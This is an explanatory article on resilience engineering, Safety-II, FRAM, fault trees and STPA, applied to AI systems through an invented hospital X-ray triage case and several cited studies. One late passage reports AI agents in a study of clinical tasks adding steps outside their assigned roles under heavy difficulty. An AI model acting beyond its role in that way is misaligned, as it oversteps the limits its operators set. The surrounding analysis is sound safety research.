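# Resilience engineering, Safety-II and FRAM for analysing AI systems

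## Accident models, fault trees and control structures

Resilience engineering is the study and design of a system's ability to keep functioning under expected and unexpected conditions. It is part of safety science, and its practitioners have worked mostly on aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They usually study sociotechnical systems, which combine people, technology, rules and organisation. Within this field, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel proposed Safety-II and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, and its followers look for lessons in everyday work. FRAM models a system as linked activities to show how ordinary variations in them combine. Researchers have begun to try these ideas on systems that contain machine learning.

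In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to rank chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. One evening the model puts an X-ray of a collapsed lung in the middle of the list. The hospital knew when it bought the model that it would rank a few urgent X-rays in every hundred too low. The X-ray also reached the list some minutes late because the network was busy, but the delay was within the limit set by the service agreement. The radiologist on duty reads from the top of the list, as the department requires, and is also scheduled to cover the emergency department. New X-rays keep arriving above this one, and by the time she opens it three hours later, the patient is in intensive care.

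Every part of this hospital worked within its tolerance. An engineer who retests the model will get the accuracy stated in the contract, and a manager who checks the radiologist's log will find that she followed the rule.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with "Autopilot" switched on hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reviews the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The Board found that both drivers had made errors, and that the car's control system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. The control system had not broken down. The Board also found that the car's design let the driver disengage from driving for long stretches, contrary to the manufacturer's warnings.

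Dobbe describes a sociotechnical AI system as including technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. From here on, "AI system" means the model together with the people, tools and rules around it, and "the model" means the trained software alone. An analyst who looks only at the model will miss some harms. In Dobbe's example of predictive policing, developers may adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a fairness test. Police officers can still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol too heavily, and those arrests then become data for retraining the model, a loop that no test of the model's logic alone will prevent.

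In *Conversation Erik Hollnagel PhD*, an interview on the American patient-safety site PSNet, Hollnagel tells a more everyday story about boundaries. Health care managers bought a standardised computer system and, expecting to save money, dismissed nearly all the secretaries. About two years later they had to rehire many of them. Hollnagel blames developers who promised too much and did not understand how people in a hospital work.

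### Three families of accident model

An accident model is a general idea of how accidents happen. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker points out in *What is Your Accident Model* that investigators apply a model whether they know it or not, and that the model determines where they look for causes.

Hollnagel's 2004 book *Barriers and Accident Prevention* sorts accident models into three families: sequential, epidemiological and systemic. A sequential model treats an accident as a chain in which each event causes the next. The classic example is Herbert Heinrich's row of dominoes, which runs from a worker's social background through a personal fault and an unsafe act to the accident and the injury. Removing one domino prevents the injury. An epidemiological model adds latent failures, which are dormant weaknesses in the organisation, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. James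 Reason drew an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in all the slices line up. A systemic model allows for accidents in which nothing is broken. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or bias) the analysis of risks*, use FRAM as their example of a systemic model. They argue that factors that are each completely safe in isolation can be dangerous in combination. For example, a good procedure may become risky with certain operators or tasks.

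In the hospital example, an investigator using the domino model would probably stop at the radiologist, because her late reading is the last human act before the harm. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would go further back and find the rota that gave her two jobs. Both would call something a failure that nobody had seen as one the day before. Bracco and Ivaldi emphasise this hindsight problem, since some holes in the defences are visible only to people who already know the outcome.

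There is reason to be cautious about ranking the three families, because Hollnagel, who drew up the classification, also built one of the models in the family that would rank highest. He did have a practical reason for wanting a new model. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, say that a growing number of accidents could not be explained by cause-effect chains or "human error". But Bracco and Ivaldi, who view FRAM favourably, do not think that any one model suits every system. A linear model may be good enough for an assembly line, and a non-linear one can represent the order of events poorly.

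### Fault trees

Bracco and Ivaldi trace causal trees and event trees, which risk managers have used for decades, to the domino picture. The fault tree is a related diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of lower-level events joined by AND and OR gates, without recording their order in time. The analyst starts with the unwanted event (the "top event") and works down, asking at each level what would be enough to cause the event above, until she reaches "basic events" whose probabilities she can estimate.

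An AND gate passes an event upwards only if all the events below it occur. An OR gate needs just one of them. If the events under a gate are independent and have probabilities p1, p2, … pn, the probability of the event above the gate is:

- for an AND gate, p1 × p2 × … × pn
- for an OR gate, 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), which for small probabilities is close to the plain sum

Suppose a ward loses electricity if its distribution panel fails, or if the mains fail and the backup generator does not start. In a given month, the mains have a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the panel has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The generator has a 1 in 20 chance of not starting when needed. The AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The OR gate combines this with the panel's 0.0001, so the chance that the ward loses electricity that month is just under 0.0006.

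The tree also yields the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, the panel failing alone and the mains and generator failing together. A single fault in the panel will therefore black out the ward, but about five-sixths of the risk comes from the second set, and a better generator would reduce that part.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in five mains failures comes from a flood that also disables the generator, the probability that the generator fails to start when the mains are down rises from 0.05 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The AND gate then gives 0.0024, nearly five times the earlier figure. Analysts know this problem well and call it common-cause failure. They can add the flood to the tree as a separate event, but only if someone has identified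 it as a possible cause.

The X-ray department is hard to model with a fault tree for another reason. In an ordinary fault tree an event either occurs or does not, so an analyst who puts a slow network under the top event "urgent scan read too late" has to decide beforehand how many minutes of delay count as slow. In the invented case the delay was inside the agreed limit, so with that limit as the threshold, the event "network slow" would not have occurred.

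### STPA

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe control actions in a structure of controllers and feedback. It is based on her accident model, STAMP, in which somebody or something must control the system to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the sources of trouble that the method can help anticipate, including software, human confusion, flawed assumptions and missing requirements.

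The analysis has four steps. The example used here is a spacecraft that has to land on its legs, from Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction*.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, here the destruction of the lander, and on the boundary of the system. Then they name the hazards. In Leveson's definition, which Dobbe quotes, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. For the lander, one hazard would be having too little thrust while still above the ground. The definition keeps attention on states that designers can do something about; they have no say over the hardness of the rock below.

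2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw the controllers, the processes they control, the control actions that go down and the feedback that comes back up. A controller may be a computer, a person or an organisation. Each has a process model, which is its current belief about the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which is its way of choosing an action given that belief. In the lander a computer commands the thrusters and receives a signal when the legs touch down.

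3. **Unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, not given, mistimed or wrongly prolonged (stopping too soon counts as well). The analysts take every control action in the diagram and go through these possibilities. Thomas's example is that the computer gives the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air.

4. **Loss scenarios.** Last, the analysts ask how each unsafe control action could come about. In the example the legs vibrate as they unfold, the computer receives a touchdown signal from the vibration, and its process model changes to "on the ground". It shuts off the thrusters and the lander crashes.

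No component has to fail in this scenario. The legs may vibrate normally as they unfold, and the computer acts correctly given its model of the situation. STPA, like FRAM, can therefore deal with accidents in which every component does its job, so FRAM's supporters cannot claim this as an advantage over STPA. In STPA the analyst draws commands and feedback, while in FRAM the analyst draws activities and how they vary.

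STPA does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, so on its own it cannot show that a risk is below a given number. Its fourth step also depends a good deal on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help new practitioners, who may get stuck at this step, and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

### From cognitive systems engineering to Safety-II

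Resilience engineering grew out of an older field that arose largely from one accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Existing theories could not explain how trained operators had been so confused about the state of the plant. Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods named the older field "cognitive systems engineering" in a 1983 paper. They proposed studying operators and machines as a single unit, a "joint cognitive system", in the workplace rather than the laboratory.

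The preface to *Safety-II in Practice* dates the first noted use of the term "resilience engineering" to 2000, in a presentation Woods made for NASA after a series of accidents in space exploration. The field itself dates from its first symposium. According to the *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*, this took place in Söderköping, Sweden, on 25–29 October 2004, and a second followed in France in November 2006. Fourteen researchers attended the first and about eighty attended the second. Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson edited the founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, published in 2006. Leveson, who invented STPA, later rejected Hollnagel's account of traditional safety work in *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020).

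Hollnagel presented the first version of FRAM in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* in 2004, the year of the first symposium, as a model for systemic accidents, and published a book on the method in 2012. Its use had widened by then. *Resilience assessment in process industries*, a 2025 review, notes that FRAM began as a tool for analysing accidents but can also be used to model systems and as an alternative to traditional risk assessment. The name Safety-II came last, in a 2013 paper by Hollnagel and colleagues and then in his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*. "Safety-I" is his label for defining safety as few adverse outcomes and learning mainly from failures. *Resilience and regulation, an odd couple*, an article on the regulation of health care, reports that he and his colleagues wanted the two views to coexist, at least for the foreseeable future.

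Resilience engineering is a field, Safety-II is a view of what safety consists of, and FRAM is a method, though writers in the field often conflate them. An investigator can use FRAM to explain a single accident, which is Safety-I work by Hollnagel's definition, and a hospital can adopt Safety-II without drawing a FRAM model. A trial showing that FRAM is unreliable would therefore be little evidence against Safety-II, and good results at a hospital that adopted Safety-II would not show that FRAM works.

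## Resilience engineering and the capacity to adapt

Hollnagel (2010) argues in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* that a resilient system sustains its operations by adjusting how it functions before, during or after a disturbance. He treats resilience as something an organisation does, so an auditor cannot establish it by counting spare machines.

Hollnagel breaks resilience down into four abilities: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. In *RAG*, a chapter of his later book *Safety-II in Practice*, he calls them "potentials" and warns that an organisation may have them but fail to use them when needed.

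### The four potentials

To respond, an organisation has to detect that something has happened, judge that it matters, know what to do and have the resources to do it in time. In the invented X-ray department, a manager could ask who is allowed to switch the model off if it starts ranking scans badly at two in the morning, and whether the staff can go back to reading scans in order of arrival.

Monitoring means watching for changes that could soon affect the work. Hollnagel wants "leading" indicators, which move before harm occurs, because a count of injured patients comes too late to prevent those injuries. He adds that people who do not understand how their organisation works tend to choose these indicators based on spurious correlations. An analyst might ask whether anyone in the X-ray department tracks how long urgent scans wait in the list. The model's accuracy on last year's test images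 would be a poor indicator, because an unchanged model will get the same score on the same images however much the patients change.

Hollnagel argues that if behaviour does not change, probably nobody has learned anything, so filling a database with accident reports does not count as learning. He adds that rare events are hard to learn from, because people need frequent and fairly similar cases and some way to confirm the lesson. It is therefore useful to ask about everyday work. For example, when a radiologist spots an urgent scan low in the list and reads it in time, does the department find out how she spotted it and then change anything?

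Anticipating means looking further ahead, to new technology, new laws or changes in what customers want. The hospital could consider what it will do when it buys new scanners whose images differ from those the developer used to train the model. Hollnagel believes that all organisations put some effort into responding but very few put serious effort into anticipating, though he offers no survey to support this.

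He does not prescribe a balance between the four. A fire brigade needs above all to be good at responding, while a sales company may need to be just as good at anticipating as at responding.

### The Resilience Assessment Grid

The Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), which Hollnagel first called the Resilience Analysis Grid, turns the four potentials into questions that people in the organisation answer with a rating. The short version has one question for each potential and six grades: excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient and missing. "Acceptable" means the organisation meets the nominal criteria, and "missing" means it has no capability. Raters should describe how the organisation typically works rather than score its recent accidents.

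A longer version splits each potential into items. Slides by Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, list ten for the potential to respond. Five of them, adapted to the X-ray department, might read:

- **Event list.** For which events does the department have a prepared response? A network fault is probably among them, but a model that ranks one type of injury too low may not be.
- **Threshold.** What has to happen before staff stop using the model's ranking?
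- **Duration.** For how many hours could they sort the scans by hand?
- **Stop rule.** On what criterion do they start using the model again?
- **Verification.** How does the department check that it is still ready, and when did it last practise?

The other five items cover how staff chose the events, how often they revise the list, how they decided on each response, how fast they can deliver it, and how many people and materials they have set aside.

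*Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) describes four phases of an assessment. The analysts first define the system, its boundaries and the period of interest. They then adapt the standard questions with help from people who know the work, collect ratings from a group of staff, and plot the results on a star-shaped chart with one axis per item. ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety agency, has a list of questions grouped by ability. One question is how an operator ensures that its operations are not drifting from expected performance. A hospital could ask almost the same question about a model.

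The result is a profile because an average can hide a missing ability. Suppose two hospitals convert their ratings to numbers, from 5 for "excellent" to 0 for "missing". The first gets 4 each for responding, monitoring and learning, and 0 for anticipating. The second gets 3 for everything. Both average 3, but Hollnagel holds that a system lacking any one of the four abilities is not resilient. Averaging also treats the step from "missing" to "deficient" as equal to the step from "satisfactory" to "excellent", and nothing in the grid justifies that.

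A profile still depends on who fills it in. Patriarca reports an assessment in a neuroanaesthesia department where resident and staff doctors rated the same seven questions about anticipation. The residents gave higher ratings for involvement in research, which Patriarca attributes to their larger role in trials. Such a gap can start a useful discussion, but it also means a hospital could change its profile by asking different people. Patriarca calls the chart a snapshot of how people rated the abilities at one moment and says it does not measure resilience itself.

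The questions are also hard to answer. Dirkx (2025), in *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare*, a master's thesis at Hasselt University, asked health workers whether they could answer 39 of Hollnagel's original questions and whether they found them relevant. Of the 32 people who opened the survey, 18 rated at least one question and 11 finished. For five of the ten monitoring questions, fewer than half of the 14 respondents said they could answer. Seven others contacted Dirkx to say they had given up because they could not understand the wording. The sample is tiny and probably leaves out the most confused people, but the results support Hollnagel's own advice in *RAG*, the following chapter of the same book, that nobody should use the questions without adapting them.

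### Woods's four meanings of resilience

Hollnagel asks what a resilient organisation must be able to do. Woods, the other founder of cognitive systems engineering, noticed that people often mean different things by "resilience". *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts these meanings into four groups.

*Rebound* is the return to normal after a disruption. The X-ray department rebounds from an hour-long network failure if the staff clear the backlog by midnight. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand anticipated disturbances. A second network line, for instance, makes the department robust to the failure of the first. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its design limits. A brittle system lacks this ability and collapses at those limits. *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting over years, through changes of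 staff, equipment and demand.

Permacomputing's short wiki entry *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* separates graceful extensibility from "graceful degradation", in which a system gets worse slowly under pressure, which only makes the breakdown milder. A system that extends gracefully has to bring in something extra, such as more people, another method or a temporary change of priorities.

Improving a system in one of these senses can make it worse in another. *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, from the Energy Academic Group at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the example of composite power line poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

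Reliability is different again. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, a paper on infrastructure such as water and power supply, define it as the probability that a system performs without failure under stated conditions for a given time. If T is the time at which the system fails, its reliability at time t is:

R(t) = Pr(T > t)

The formula does not cover what happens after T. Engineers who maximise R(t) may tune the system so closely to normal operation that it cannot reroute or repair itself when something they did not model happens. Spare routes and flexible connections can also reduce reliability, because they add parts that can fail. Paglioni and colleagues criticise resilience engineering for concentrating on returning to a single stable state. This is fair to say of work on rebound, but graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability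 both concern systems that do not simply go back to how they were.

Machine-learning researchers often define robustness narrowly, calling a classifier f robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x. An X-ray model would pass such a test if a slightly darker or noisier copy of each image got the same rank as the original. The tester picks the kind of change and the size of ε beforehand, so the test covers only disturbances somebody has thought of. This is also robustness in Woods's sense, applied to one component.

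Now suppose a coach crash brings forty badly injured people to the hospital. The model correctly puts all forty scans in its most urgent category, so its ranking no longer helps the radiologist decide which of them to open first. The department will cope if a manager can call in radiologists from home, if surgeons can read some of the scans at the bedside, and if somebody has the authority to postpone routine work. None of this involves the model, and no test of the model's accuracy or robustness could show whether the hospital can do it.

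### Who adapts in an AI system

A radiologist may notice that the model ranks scans from the portable machine too low, and start opening those first. She can do this the same evening, without a budget. But the adjustment works only on her shifts. It also hides the fault, because urgent scans still reach a doctor in time, so the waiting times look normal and nobody tells the developer.

The organisation adapts more slowly. Managers might drop the rule that radiologists read from the top of the list, or change the rota so that whoever reads scans does not also cover the emergency department. Those changes affect every shift, but somebody has to tell the managers what the radiologist knows.

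The model itself usually adapts last. Developers normally keep a deployed model's parameters fixed between updates, so the X-ray model will make the same mistake every night until they retrain it. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in several steps, can adapt more because it can retry a failed step or change its plan. The adjustment may disappear when the task ends, though, unless the developers have given the agent a memory. An update can also make people's learned habits harmful. If the retrained model ranks portable scans correctly but ranks some other kind too low, the radiologist's habit of opening portable scans first will delay those other scans further.

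Much of a system's capacity to adapt therefore lies with people whose job descriptions do not mention it. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, which summarises a 2018 essay by Woods, attributes this capacity to people at the "sharp end", who deal with the work directly. Organisations routinely sacrifice this capacity for efficiency by optimising for expected conditions until they have no slack left. Hollnagel's story of the dismissed hospital secretaries is an example.

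The same could happen in the X-ray department. Suppose a clerk sorted the scans before the hospital bought the model. She was slower than the software, but she phoned the ward when a request form did not match an image, and she knew whom to call when the night radiologist fell behind. When the hospital abolishes her post, its accounts record the salary saved but not the phone calls, which nobody logged. The remaining staff also get out of practice at sorting by hand, so the department loses its fallback. A few anecdotes cannot show how often this happens, but they do show why ordinary performance figures would miss the loss, which only appears on an unusual night.

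Keeping a small team to help the software may not be enough either. If twenty agents each need help 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a supervisor will have on average 0.2 requests waiting. A network fault that stops all twenty will produce twenty requests at once. The fault is a shared cause of failure, like the flood that disables both the mains and the backup generator. A hospital that sets its staffing by the average will have too few people when the agents fail together.

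### Attempts to measure resilience in AI agents

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies existing reliability measures to AI systems, such as the failure rate and the mean time between failures (operating time divided by the number of failures). A service that runs for 720 hours and fails three times has a mean of 240 hours. The paper demonstrates its framework on system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data are useful for studying outages and how quickly a service recovers from them, which covers reliability and rebound. But they would not show whether the hospital's ranking service was repeatedly placing cases of collapsed lung in the middle of the list, which it could do all month without an outage.

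Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, look to the study of human organisations for ways to make groups of agents reliable. An engineer could, for example, split a task among specialised agents, as a company splits work among departments, if the gain outweighs the extra failures from poor coordination. The paper takes a position and argues for it, without an experiment of its own, but it does propose a criterion. An organisational principle H is constructive if it gives system S a higher expected score R on a set of tasks 𝒯 than a baseline principle H₀:

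E_𝒯[R(S; H)] > E_𝒯[R(S; H₀)]

The criterion rewards ordinary performance if the engineer fills 𝒯 with familiar tasks, and robustness if she includes known disturbances. It cannot measure how the agents would handle an event outside 𝒯. Xian and colleagues cite Woods on the difficulty of moving agents from simulation to the real world, but their inequality does not address it.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) contains the most detailed measurements. The researchers tested ten methods for controlling household robots on 400 simulated tasks. They disturbed the robots' physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of instructions. They took their concepts from Woods's list.

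The researchers measure rebound by a recovery cost, which covers the steps from when the agent departs from its normal course until it returns to acceptable execution. For each step, they multiply the time taken, relative to a normal step, by a measure of excess effort and risk. They then add up the products and divide by the work that remained when the disturbance occurred. They measure stability by β, the largest change in a measure of erratic behaviour per unit of disturbance, so a lower β is better. To measure what they call graceful extensibility, they raise the stress λ from 0 to 1 and look for the "stress capacity" λ\*, the highest level at which the agent still performs acceptably.

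In successful runs, disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. A success rate alone would not have shown this, since the agents finished the task in both cases. These are the results for six of the ten methods:

| Method | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability β (lower is better) | Stress capacity λ\* (higher is better) | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
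| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2% |
| Baseline | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0% |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion puts 4.8 times as much effort into recovery. No method is best on every measure, and the baseline ranks second of the ten on both stability and stress capacity. CycleVLA has a high stress capacity (λ\*) but fails at more than three-quarters of its tasks, so λ\* alone is a poor basis for a buyer's choice.

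The researchers then tried to improve the agents one measure at a time. A change aimed at recovery lowered the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but a separate score for completion under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819. A change aimed at extensibility raised that completion score from 0.833 to 0.917, but it also raised the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. This looks like the trade-off with the power poles.

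The recovery cost is a reasonable measure of rebound, and β captures robustness. The label graceful extensibility does not fit λ\*, because Woods reserves the term for surprises that exceed what the designers prepared for, whereas here the researchers choose the disturbances, their severity and the thresholds for acceptable performance. λ\* measures how far robustness extends and how gradually performance declines. Its formula is also lenient. At each stress level the researchers compute five ratios, for progress, completed subgoals, recovery, stability and safety, with 1 as the pass mark. They then average the lowest few, so a safety ratio of 0.8 and a progress ratio of 1.2 could together count as acceptable. They leave out sustained adaptability because they consider it harder to observe while an agent carries out a task.

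None of these measures includes the people around the agent. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) come closer to including them in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*. They took twelve tasks from hospital and clinic work, such as registering emergency patients and monitoring people overnight in a sleep clinic, and wrote a series of worsening problems for each. Every stage added bad news about the technology, the patient and the staffing, while earlier problems remained unsolved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each did every task five times, for a total of 120 runs. At each stage the model wrote a plan of action, and the researchers coded who would have to do the work.

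Under light difficulty, the agent asked for human support in 10 of the 120 plans, and no plan depended on a person to finish the core task. Under medium difficulty, it asked for support in 111 plans, and 54 depended on a person. Under heavy difficulty, it asked for support in all 120, and 88 depended on a person. Only 62 of the heavy-difficulty plans directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. The other 58 left out who should help, what they should do, or both.

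Some of this increase comes from the design. Bai and colleagues wrote the later stages to take away the agent's resources and ways to recover, which left it fewer options besides asking for help. The agents wrote text about scripted events, with no tools to use and no nurses to answer them. One researcher did the coding and a second reviewed it. The figures therefore cannot predict how often a deployed agent would need a person.

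This study comes closest of these to graceful extensibility because it examines where extra capacity comes from when an agent's own methods are not enough. Sometimes the agent went beyond its role. At the medium stage, for example, a registration agent told an injured person to keep firm pressure on a bandage, and under heavy difficulty 49 of the plans included steps outside the agent's nominal job. The researchers did not judge whether such steps were appropriate. More often the extra capacity came from people, and the plans assumed that someone would be free to help. A hospital that had dismissed its registration clerks when it installed the agent would need to find someone else to do this.

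## Safety-II: studying why things usually go right

Hospitals investigate when a patient is harmed, but the X-ray department keeps almost no record of how its staff keep patients safe on most evenings, when nothing goes wrong. Hollnagel's Safety-II focuses on this ordinary, successful work. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his definition of safety: "a condition where the number of successful outcomes is as high as possible".

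### Hollnagel's argument

Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, gave most of the argument five years before he used the name. It has four steps:

1. Working conditions never quite match the plan, because nobody can write complete instructions for a system that changes while they are describing it.
2. People therefore adjust what they do to the situation. They have limited time and resources, so their adjustments are approximate.
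3. These adjustments are the reason work usually succeeds, and also the reason it occasionally fails.
4. An organisation cannot prevent the failures by removing the adjustments, because it would lose the successes too. It has to find out how ordinary work succeeds and manage the variation in it.

The first step applies to systems that Hollnagel calls intractable. A system is tractable if people know how it works and can describe it without too much detail before it changes. A water pump is tractable, but an emergency department is not. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) point out that the department's work instructions assume enough capacity for the patients who arrive. When capacity runs short, staff order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, or use an assessment unit as extra space. Hollnagel adds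 that people's performance would vary even with perfect instructions, because they get tired or bored, respond to what colleagues expect, and work in heat or noise.

A common adjustment is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the subject of a book Hollnagel published in 2009. People seldom have time to be as careful as they could be, so they give up some thoroughness to finish on time, or some speed to be sure. Suppose the radiologist needs four minutes to compare a new scan with the patient's older ones. On a night with thirty scans, comparing every one would make the last patients wait about two hours longer, so she compares only when something looks odd. This habit gets nearly everyone a timely reading, but one night, working the same way as always, she misses a small change that an older scan would have revealed.

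The example also illustrates the difference between work-as-imagined (work as procedures, designers and managers describe it) and work-as-done (how people carry it out). Hollnagel (2017) cites a count of about 75 clinical guidelines and policies that apply to emergency surgery on a broken hip. A surgical team is unlikely to have all of them in mind at once.

Verhagen and colleagues describe a secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients' blood-thinning drugs around the time of surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from the usual practice, the secretary could phone the doctors and ask whether they had meant it. A manager who redesigned the job from the written procedures would remove this check without knowing it existed. But work-as-done may also include shortcuts that nobody should keep, so a manager who finds a gap between procedure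 and practice cannot tell from the gap alone which to change.

Hollnagel's best-known illustration is that a task that fails once in 10,000 times goes right 9,999 times. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) complain that organisations fill databases with the one failure and collect hardly anything on the rest. They acknowledge that hospitals fail more often than this, harming between a few per cent and 10 per cent of inpatients depending on how one counts. They also note that a hospital that measures safety by failures has less to measure as it gets safer, and its safety staff find it harder to justify their budget.

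The ratio of successes to failures is less informative than it looks, because the number of successes depends on the unit used to count them. Hollnagel (2018), in *Implementing resilient health care*, cites a company that has one significant undesirable event per 300,000 hours worked, so that 299,999 hours go right. If the company counted minutes instead, it would have 17,999,999 successes. Neither count shows how much anyone could learn from a single success.

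### What a study of an AI system would collect

Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, describe what a safety specialist should look for in everyday work. Their list includes the problems that front-line staff face, how staff detect and handle surprises, and where pressure from costs or schedules leads people to discount a risk. In the X-ray department, an observer could collect:

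- ordinary sessions, meaning whole shifts (quiet ones too), with the order in which the model listed the scans and the order in which staff read them
- overrides, when the radiologist departs from the ranking, together with what prompted her
- repairs, such as a phone call to the ward about a request form that does not match its image
- workarounds, which are regular habits like opening scans from the portable machine first

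Software logs can supply part of this information. A log may show that the radiologist opened the ninth scan first, but not that a nurse had just rung about that patient, so somebody has to watch the work or ask. Staff also have to feel safe answering. If managers punish every departure from procedure, staff will describe work-as-imagined instead of what they actually do.

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, provides none of this. Suppose the department reviews 1,000 urgent scans from ordinary shifts. In these invented figures, "in time" means within the hospital's limit:

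| | Read in time | Read late |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranked the scan correctly | 955 | 5 |
| Model ranked the scan too low | 38 | 2 |

A benchmark made from these scans would show that the model was right on 960 of them, or 96 per cent. Incident reports would cover at most the seven late scans. A Safety-II study would also examine the 38 scans that the model ranked too low but staff still read in time. If staff stopped catching such scans, the number of late ones could rise from 7 to 45, and the model's accuracy would still be 96 per cent.

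A more accurate model can even leave more patients waiting too long. A new model that ranked only 30 scans too low would score 97 per cent. But if the radiologist did not recognise its mistakes and read all 30 late, along with the same five correctly ranked scans, 35 patients would wait too long instead of seven. The hospital still needs benchmarks because it can run them before it buys a model, when there is no everyday work with that model to observe.

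### Rare losses and shrinking margins

Frequent success may tell an observer little about rare disasters. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, someone who watches 100 cases has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Even 10,000 cases without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate could be far too high for failures that kill many people.

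A defender of Safety-II can reply that the observer is looking for the conditions that combine to cause an accident, not estimating its rate. These conditions may be common even when the accident is rare. In the case of the collapsed lung, the network was slow, the radiologist had two jobs, and new scans kept arriving above the urgent one. An observer might well have seen each of these on ordinary evenings.

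This reply works for accidents that arise from combinations of everyday variation, but some losses have another cause. Leveson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient. She attributes the overdose to a design flaw combined with changes in the operator's behaviour over time. Somebody watching the operators might have noticed the change in behaviour, but watching successful treatments would probably not have revealed the flaw in the machine.

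Work can also keep succeeding while its safety margins shrink. Leveson draws on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who held that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limits of safe operation and often find those limits only by crossing them. Someone who skips a step and sees no harm comes to believe that skipping it is safe. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), another critique of Safety-II, quotes a description of resilience engineering as concerned with working close to the boundaries of failure.

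In Hollnagel's 2008 paper, a resilient system keeps "a constant sense of unease" rather than becoming complacent. Provan and colleagues want organisations to monitor the points where safety margins may be eroding. This requires measuring the distance to a limit, because a count of successes will not show it. If the hospital's limit for urgent scans is 60 minutes and the slowest reading took 35 minutes in January and 58 in June, every scan in both months was a success, but the margin shrank from 25 minutes to 2.

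Rasmussen's problem remains where nobody knows the limit. Doctors can agree on a maximum waiting time, but it is much harder to say how far a radiologist can rely on the ranking before she stops noticing its mistakes. A hazard analysis such as STPA can identify some of these limits in advance, so Safety-II is easier to defend on this point if the hospital also does preventive engineering.

### Leveson's critique and Safety-III

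Leveson thinks engineers have been doing preventive work all along. In 2020, after 40 years in safety engineering, she wrote that Safety-I did not describe the field as she knew it. Hollnagel had claimed, for example, that accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. She replied that she had never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". She called Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II "a giant step backward". She also accused Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products and systems, which have different histories and methods.

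In a later paper on health care, Leveson makes the point with hospital examples. Hospitals introduce infection control without waiting for an outbreak. She writes that engineers eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise make it rarer, and otherwise limit the damage. Staff can confuse the tubes that deliver drugs, oxygen and food, so the best solution is to make connectors that cannot fit the wrong tube, which is more effective than a rule telling staff to check the tubes.

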